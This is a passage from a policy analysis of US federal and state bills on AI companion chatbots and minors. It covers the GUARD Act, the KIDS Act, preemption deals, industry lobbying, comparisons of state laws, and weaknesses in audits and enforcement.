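Parents have no commercial interest in a ban, but lawyers who represent families can profit from laws that make it easier to sue. The lawyers' interest explains little of the support for the GUARD Act, which gives families no new right to sue. A bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin introduced in November would matter more to lawyers, because it would stop companies from using their terms of service to force cases about children harmed online into private arbitration, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Without such a rule, a company might keep a family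 out of court even where state law lets them sue.

The parents won over the Judiciary Committee, but not the Senate's leaders. The GUARD Act has been eligible for a full Senate vote since 11 May, and the House has its own version, H.R. 8623. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September the GUARD Act's two main sponsors were pressing for a vote on a different bill, which would create a federal programme to test advanced AI. AI agents had recently hacked into outside systems, and AI company staff had warned publicly of catastrophe, so concern about children's AI companions had to compete with a newer fear for attention.

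### Family accounts and other rivals

The CHATBOT Act would let children use chatbots under their parents' supervision. Companies would have to provide "family accounts" for children under 13, with parental consent, strict default settings and tools for monitoring use. According to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, the bill would also limit addictive features and ban targeted advertising to minors. Committee staff said that AI companies had seen the text, that staff expected to change it, and that their goal was a law that could survive a First Amendment challenge.

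OpenAI had good commercial reasons to like this approach. It already offered parental controls and linked accounts, so its extra cost would be small, and the bill would not take away its teenage users. The approach also places much of the work on parents, as the bereaved families complained. It does little for children who give a false age or whose parents never set up the account. EFF opposes both the ban and this bill, the main alternative to it. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress should not choose how families supervise children.

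On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved a package of online safety bills that included family accounts for chatbots. The vote was unanimous, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). The package also includes the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

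Two of the CHATBOT Act's co-sponsors, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California, had introduced a much stricter bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that the bill would require a risk assessment before a company offers a chatbot to children, and an independent audit every year with a public summary. It would also bar chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or make them dependent. The bill resembles the June draft of Adam's Law, which California's legislators later changed to make audits less frequent. The SAFE KIDS Act would also ban all advertising to children in chatbots, while Adam's Law allows some labelled advertisements. The ban would hurt Character.AI and close off a source of revenue that OpenAI had begun to develop.

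In July, Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act 2.0. It would ban romantic or manipulative conversations with minors and require age checks, usage limits and a warning to parents if a child expresses suicidal thoughts. According to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), the bill would set separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. If the standards for educational chatbots were lighter, companies would have a reason to describe their products as educational.

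The House chose a broader package with milder rules. Its KIDS Act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and companies to provide parental controls. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority required under the procedure used. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that platforms would need only "reasonable policies" against certain harms, a weaker requirement than KOSA's duty of care. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Blumenthal had already called the revised bill "dead in the Senate". Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

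That criticism is fair for companion chatbots. A notice that a chatbot is artificial would have done little for Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine unless a parent had also used the controls. The House bill's sponsors could reply that their bill had passed a chamber and none of the stricter bills had.

| Bill | Main rules for chatbots and minors | Known positions | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
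| GUARD Act | Ban on companions | Bereaved parents for; EFF against | Ready for a Senate vote since 11 May |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts, limits on addictive features | OpenAI for; EFF against | Family accounts in the Senate committee package of 5 August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments, yearly audits, no advertising | Sponsors only | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in June |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Age checks, usage limits, no romance | Sponsors only | Introduced in July |
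| KIDS Act | AI notices, parental controls | Both parties' leaders on the House committee for; 44 attorneys general and several senators against | Passed the House on 29 June |

All five bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. Mollenkamp reported in mid-November that senators hoped to pass some online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. The measure already attached to the Senate's version would let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms, but it is not a chatbot bill.

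### Why companies want preemption

Federal preemption of state laws can save a company more than any single concession from a state legislature. New York bars chatbots from using anything personal that a 17-year-old said in an earlier session, while California allows it with safeguards. A company therefore has to build two versions or apply New York's rule everywhere. ITIF counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well.

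A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules that companies must also follow, or a ceiling, which replaces the state rules. The GUARD Act sets a floor because it preserves any state law that is at least as protective. The KIDS Act does too, after Democrats negotiated a change to the original version. Companies that want a single national rule therefore gain little from either.

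The 44 attorneys general still feared that the KIDS Act would weaken state enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Frank Pallone, the bill's Democratic negotiator, insisted that states could keep stronger laws. A federal minimum standard can still cause disputes, because a company can argue in court that a state law is different from the federal rule rather than stronger.

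### Trading child safety for preemption

Concerns about child safety helped defeat the first major attempt at preemption. In mid-2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for some child-safety laws, then abandoned it as inadequate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

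OpenAI, Meta and Google were soon pressing the White House and Congress to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Republicans circulated new wording in November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order in December that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order also called for a federal law that would override state rules but leave child-safety protections alone.

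In June 2026 the White House offered Congress a deal, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). States would be barred from regulating AI for three years, and in return Congress would pass KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or appearance. Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the 2025 attempt, was leading work on the text.

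The exchange would have given child-safety groups the duty of care for social media that they had sought for years. How much they gave up would have depended on whether the freeze covered chatbot laws. If it did, and ran from mid-2026, it would have suspended New York's ban and most of Adam's Law before they took effect, and lasted past the January 2029 deadline for the first Californian audits. KOSA would not have replaced those rules, because its main duties concern social media.

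The exchange would also have divided the industry. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's AI start-ups would have gained relief from state laws and given up little, because most of them do not run large social networks. Meta and Google would have gained the same relief, but only by accepting a new duty of care for Instagram and YouTube.

Nineteen days after the report, the House passed its KIDS Act without either part of the exchange, the duty of care or the override of state AI laws. PYMNTS notes that many Republican senators and technology companies wanted the override and expected the Senate to return to it.

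In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a separate 269-page draft bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected.

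The two representatives then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but it explicitly preserves protections for minors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed going further by making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Democrats will control the House from January, so a federal minimum is now more likely than a freeze.

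In September, Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different plan. Their draft would have required developers to design their models to avoid catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether it would have overridden state laws on AI companions. If it had, states would have lost their rules on chatbot romance in return for federal rules on biological and nuclear threats. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

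The White House had less to offer by then. Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. But without federal preemption, companies still faced state laws even if the federal government did little, which helps explain why some have asked Congress for rules.

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) asked Congress to require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban game-like rewards and make chatbots direct users who mention self-harm to help. Google could meet these design rules without giving up its teenage users. It wants the federal government to take the lead on the most advanced models, with audits under an industry-funded body whose reports would be confidential.

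The executive branch has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. In May Colorado rewrote its general AI law (which is separate from its chatbot act) while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, so a lawsuit can influence a legislature before any court rules.

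### Lobbying and election spending

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI about $3 million. Federal filings don't break these totals down by bill, so they don't show how much either company spent on the GUARD Act. They also don't fully measure access to lawmakers. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of Zuckerberg after a meeting in Thune's office in March, but the caption doesn't give the topic of the meeting.

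Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the industry's side, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate that spending with candidates. Its leading donors included Andreessen Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave their own money rather than the company's. The committee wants one national AI policy instead of different state laws, so its purpose has much more to do with preemption than with companion chatbots.

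In November 2025 the committee announced that the first candidate it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had written a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. Bores later sponsored the Assembly version of New York's companion ban. The committee had chosen to oppose him before that bill existed, so its campaign cannot have begun as a response to the bill.

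Meta created its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025 to support friendly candidates in state elections. Its stated aims included giving parents control over how children use apps and AI. That wording appeals to worried parents and favours family accounts over a ban. Meta's political spending in California was separate from this PAC.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead the wider Public First effort, which also has super PACs for candidates of each party. The group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong federal rules. Anthropic already restricts Claude to adults, so it has less to lose from companion laws than its competitors. But its gift mainly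 concerned the risks of advanced AI. The funding resembles Smith and Yandle's cooperative mode.

The spending on both sides shows that AI companies disagree about federal policy, but it is poor evidence of their views on AI companions. A candidate who opposes state AI laws in general may still vote to keep chatbots from flirting with children.

### Who funds the campaign groups

Campaign groups have financial backers too, and American nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned in California and New York, started with money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, and from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that favours stronger antitrust enforcement. Neither funder sells chatbots, but their support fits a long-standing aim of limiting large technology companies, which may explain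 why the group opposes them on many other subjects.

Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024 to develop AI guidance for families, two years before their joint ballot measure, but did not disclose the financial terms. It still sponsored California's AB 1064, which OpenAI's lobbyists opposed, and helped write New York's ban. These were two of the strictest chatbot bills in the country, so the partnership probably did not buy its loyalty, though it may have made it easier for the two sides to negotiate in 2026.

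## Which safety rules survive, and how well the theory explains it

Twelve states have passed general laws on companion chatbots, and large AI companies already followed most of the rules these laws share. All twelve require a notice that the chatbot is artificial and a protocol for suicidal users, while only California requires independent audits or sets default time limits. Public choice theory predicts much of this pattern, but it poorly predicts several of California's rules. The states also copied one another heavily, so their laws provide less evidence than twelve independent laws would.

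### What the twelve states require

The counts below start from a July comparison by two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, and add Adam's Law and New York's S 9051, which governors signed later. The counts are by state because California and New York each have two laws. JCOTS's higher figure of 16 probably includes narrower laws, such as Utah's on mental-health chatbots. The last column covers seven bills with well-documented drafts: SB 243, Adam's Law, and the 2026 bills in Oregon, Nebraska, Colorado, Hawaii and New York.

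| Provision | States, out of 12 | Recorded changes in the seven bills |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | 12 | Weakened in SB 243 and Oregon; strengthened in Hawaii |
| Crisis protocol | 12 | Referrals kept; extra duties weakened in SB 243, Oregon and Adam's Law |
| Limits on sexual content for minors | 11 | Added to SB 243 |
| Limits on engagement rewards or emotional dependence | 11 | Removed from SB 243; partly removed in Hawaii; strengthened in Adam's Law and New York |
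| Age assurance | 4 | Strengthened in New York |
| Private right of action | 3 | Removed in New York; narrowed in Adam's Law; kept in SB 243 and Oregon |
| Ban for minors, including conditional bans | 2 | Kept in New York |
| Default time limits | 1 | Kept in Adam's Law |
| Independent audits | 1 | Removed from SB 243; weakened in Adam's Law |

States that share a provision may still require different things. Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska mainly forbid variable rewards, such as points or badges that arrive at unpredictable intervals. Connecticut, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington prohibit a longer list of manipulative tactics, and most of these states forbid a chatbot from acting lonely or abandoned when a child tries to leave.

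Age assurance rules also vary by state. Colorado requires companies to estimate every user's age, while Georgia requires a check only before someone can use features that may produce sexually explicit content. California lets a company skip the check if it gives all users the protections meant for children, as Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026).

Connecticut adopted a rule much like the one in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). A Virginia bill with a similar condition went to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study instead of becoming law.

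The penalties differ even more than the rules. Georgia allows up to $10,000 for each knowing violation and treats each affected user on each day as a separate violation. If a company knowingly broke a rule for 1,000 children over ten days, it could owe $100 million. In Idaho or Iowa, the same company would owe at most $500,000.

### Four predictors of survival

Four features might help a rule survive industry lobbying: it costs large companies little, their products already comply with it, officials can easily check compliance, and it creates no open-ended liability. The next table rates each provision from the point of view of a company like OpenAI or Google. A "yes" counts as a correct prediction if at least six states have adopted the provision, and a "no" counts as correct if fewer have.

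| Provision | Cheap for large firms | Already in their products | Easy to verify | No open-ended liability | In at least six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards and dependence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age assurance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
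| Private right of action | No | – | – | No | No |
| Ban for minors | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Time limits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct predictions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 9 | |

The best predictor by far of whether a provision is common is whether large companies' products already comply with it. Guessing that every provision would be rare would have been right for five of the nine. Low cost predicted only slightly better than that guess, and ease of verification and the absence of open-ended liability did no better.

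That result is somewhat uncertain because the ratings are judgements, and changing a few of them would change the scores. Companies may also have added features because they expected the laws. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, after most of these states had acted. A better test would record what each product did on the day a legislator introduced each bill.

The table also measures how far a rule spread, which is different from whether it survived. In March, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) surveyed 98 bills and found none that set session limits. Time limits were rare mainly because hardly anyone had proposed them. When someone proposed time limits in California, legislators kept them, but they removed audit requirements from one bill and weakened those in the next.

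### Where the predictors fail

Industry influence does not easily explain California's time limits. TechNet opposed them, and ChatGPT for Teens had break reminders but no announced two-hour cap. The limits may have survived because a number is hard to weaken without anyone noticing, as with Britain's £2 betting limit. They also place little burden on general assistants.

California and Washington, home to Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, are two of the three states that allow private suits. If fear of lawsuits decided the matter, the states where technology companies are strongest should be the least likely to allow them. Washington seems to have followed its own precedent. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the state's chatbot law lets people sue in the same way as its earlier health data law. Legislators in both states did limit the risk to companies. California's SB 243 requires an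 actual injury, and Washington caps the extra damages a court may add at $25,000.

Low cost fails most clearly to explain which rules survive in the case of audits. A large company can afford one, but TechNet fought them in 2025 and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to their terms in 2026. The fee may matter less than the legal risk, because an audit can put a weakness in writing, and a bereaved family's lawyer could later use that record to argue that the company knew about it.

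The other predictions about companies had equally mixed results. OpenAI and Google supported laws that matched their products, as predicted. But no large company is known to have resisted the audit exemption for smaller firms in Adam's Law, although the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that they would. Meta is suing over Californian feed rules even though it promised similar changes in a settlement. New York's ban applies to ChatGPT as well as small specialist apps. Age-check vendors hardly appear in the public debate over chatbots, despite having an obvious reason to lobby for strict proof of age.

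The industry also disagreed about where to make the rules. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill that became Adam's Law "an important step in the right direction", although the Chamber's coalition opposed the bill unless it was amended. The letter contrasted the legislature, where everyone could take part, with the recent ballot proposals, including one from OpenAI.

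### Other explanations for the same pattern

Legislators may have dropped some rules because they expected to lose in court. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that requiring repeated notices, and reports on users' suicidal statements, could raise First Amendment questions about compelled speech. Legislators worried about this would cut rules on speech and keep the others. Hawaii partly fits, because its negotiators deleted rules on manipulative and romantic replies after the attorney general's office said some terms were undefined. New York did the reverse, dropping families' right to sue but keeping bans on flattery and personal opinions, which plainly concern what a chatbot says. Industry pressure can explain that choice, but worry about the First Amendment can't.

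Public anger is a better explanation for the crisis protocols. By March, plaintiffs, most of them parents, had filed thirteen lawsuits over chatbots, and many bills addressed the failures they alleged. But crisis referrals are popular and cost companies little, so they don't show whether anger or industry influence mattered more. A better test is a rule that angry parents want and companies find burdensome. California's duty to warn parents was such a rule, but legislators made it optional when a company gives the child a direct link to a crisis line. New York's ban was another, and it passed almost intact. Anger may also lead to lawsuits instead of new laws. Florida, where Sewell Setzer lived, is not among the twelve states, but its attorney general sued OpenAI in June.

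Copying explains much of the similarity between the laws. JCOTS lists Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington as states whose proposals followed SB 243. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also have the same $500,000 cap on penalties, the same starting date and the same standard for knowing that a user is a minor. The twelve states therefore made far fewer than twelve independent decisions.

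Five of the seven states left out SB 243's private right of action, which companies disliked, so legislators were not simply copying the bill. Only Oregon and Washington kept it. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington required hourly AI notices for minors, compared with every three hours in SB 243. The copies were often stricter on a rule that is cheap to follow and weaker on lawsuits, as large companies would have preferred. Party politics does not fully explain the pattern, because Democrats control Connecticut and Colorado, which dropped the right to sue, as well as Oregon and Washington, which kept it.

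Some changes fixed careless drafting. New York's original bill would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I", and few people would have needed a commercial motive to remove that rule. Changes meant to fix drafting should close loopholes as well as open them. Georgia and Washington did both by exempting customer-service bots but covering any that sustain a relationship with the user. Removing the audits from SB 243, by contrast, did not make the bill clearer.

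The protection for companies that supply AI models to others is a less obvious case. It is reasonable to hold the company that runs a chatbot responsible for it. Connecticut excludes a supplier only to the extent that the supplier does not decide how the chatbot is used, what its interface looks like or where it is offered. This ties responsibility to control, so a concern for fairness is enough to explain it. Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska protect suppliers more broadly when another company builds an unlawful chatbot with their model. That is more protection than fairness seems to require, and industry influence is a more plausible explanation there, though the wording does not show who asked for it.

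### Can the theory be proved wrong?

Critics of public choice theory complain that it can explain any outcome. Theorists can attribute OpenAI's support for a bill to a desire to burden its rivals, and its opposition to a desire to avoid the cost. They can call the alliance cooperative if campaigners work with the company, or say the company is covertly using the campaigners' language if they don't. New York's ban had no visible commercial sponsor, but a theorist could still point to the age-check vendors or therapists who gain from it.

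This criticism is fair when someone looks for a winner after a law has passed, because almost every law benefits somebody. The theory's defenders can reply that it also makes predictions about exemptions and sponsors, which researchers can check against amendments, letters and testimony. For a real test, they must look at the record only after naming the companies that the theory predicts will ask for an exemption. They must also accept that a beneficiary who never asked for anything isn't evidence for the theory.

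The theory explains the exemptions fairly well. Large AI companies sell their models to other businesses, so they should want protection from their customers' mistakes. At least six of the twelve states provide it in some form, and most also exempt stand-alone voice assistants, which Google, Apple and Amazon sell. Several of the same companies also stood to gain from an exemption for chatbots inside larger services, but legislators in Colorado and Hawaii narrowed or removed it.

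The theory explains the role of sponsors less well. Google supported Arizona's bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's ban is a more serious problem for Yandle's claim that moral appeals alone cannot secure a lasting law, though it takes effect only in January 2027. If the ban's list of forbidden features is still intact several years later, with no company or profession defending it, Yandle will have been wrong about this case. If legislators instead exempt general assistants and keep the ban for specialist apps, his theory will look much stronger.

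Companies' silence should also count when it is evidence against a motive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that large companies would publicly oppose the audit exemption if they wanted to burden small rivals, and a 10% chance if they didn't (both figures are invented). The chance of silence is then 40% with the motive and 90% without it, so their silence should reduce the odds that they had the motive by more than half. Small firms' political influence may explain the exemption instead, but that explanation should not count as a success for the theory of raising rivals' costs.

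### How rules weaken after enactment

A law can lose much of its effect through weak enforcement, without any further vote. Nine of the twelve states rely on attorneys general alone to enforce their laws, and JCOTS warns that these offices often have too little money and too many other consumer cases. These limits matter less when states work together. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. They sued under their consumer-protection laws and did not need a special chatbot law.

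Tight budgets can also weaken a bill before it passes. In its April version, Adam's Law required California's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected this to be a major yearly cost. The official summary of the final law, which GovBuddy reproduces, does not mention the report. Saving money is a plausible reason for dropping it, but companies also benefit if the public learns less about their audits.

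The companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those in the ordinary system to falsely report that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

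California provides some protection against dishonest audits by requiring the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state also passed what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. The threat of perjury strongly deters auditors from inventing results but does little to stop them from judging a company generously. The audit examines whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, so a company could pass because it had documented its measures against emotional reliance, even if children still became dependent on the chatbot.

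Confidentiality makes a lenient audit harder to discover. The attorney general receives audit summaries but can get a full report only for cause, and must keep it secret. If a summary omits a serious weakness, the attorney general may never have grounds to request the report that describes it. The law also requires a system for the public to report problems, but it sends complaints directly to the company.

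The meaning of "reasonable measures" is also unsettled, and companies can influence it through regulations and voluntary standards. In August, Colorado's attorney general proposed judging such measures partly by how well a company tests its chatbot, monitors it, fixes problems and documents the work. Tobey and colleagues expect regulators and courts in other states to look at the final version. The proposed factors are sensible, but they may favor large companies, which already employ people to produce such records.

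In *AI Chatbot Companions*, Protzmann offers companies help from BBB National Programs, an industry self-regulation body where she works. Common Sense Media and others are also developing voluntary standards. If courts come to treat such a standard as proof of reasonable care, whoever writes it will have more influence than many legislators did.

Regulations can strengthen a law too. When someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, California's device signal may not be available. Under the attorney general's proposed rules for that case, a company could not rely on the user's own statement of age. It could use facial age estimation or official identification, among other methods. A child who uses an app may face a weaker check than one who uses a browser, because the device signal requires no proof of age.

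### Harms that develop over many conversations

Even a well-enforced law can miss the harm that matters most. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares New York's 2025 law and SB 243 with an Australian code and OpenAI's own policies, and concludes that current laws focus too much on particular harmful messages and narrow groups of vulnerable users. Dependence, growing delusions and withdrawal from other people can develop over months of ordinary chats that may never mention suicide or sex, such as when a chatbot tells someone every night that it understands them better than their friends do.

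The most common rule, which requires notices that a chatbot is a machine, does little to prevent emotional attachment. People can know that they are talking to a machine and still become attached to it, and some deliberately ignore the fact to enjoy the conversation more. Fraser and colleagues still support the notices because they are cheap and may help some users. OpenAI's policies went further than either state law by addressing emotional reliance and moving severely distressed users to a less emotive model. But these measures depend on detecting distress reliably, which OpenAI admits is difficult, and outsiders cannot enforce them or see how well they work.

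Fraser and colleagues prefer the Australian code's approach to oversight, in which companies draft rules and the online safety regulator decides whether to approve them and can enforce them with large fines. They acknowledge that close cooperation between companies and the regulator may increase the risk of regulatory capture. Ciriello also has an honorary advisory role with the regulator, so he is not fully impartial. Even so, their preference suggests that industry involvement in writing a rule matters less if an independent body can reject the draft and punish violations.

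Adam's Law and New York's ban came after this analysis and address part of it by restricting simulated relationships with children. Adults in those states still get mainly notices and crisis referrals, although the deaths Fraser and colleagues describe include that of a Belgian father who had been talking to a chatbot on Chai.

One proposal is a general duty of care, which would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. It would cover manipulative designs that nobody has yet thought to forbid, but it would also create the open-ended liability that companies resist most. Britain originally planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but pressure for certainty turned it into fairly specific rules. Companies that follow those rules are protected from liability.
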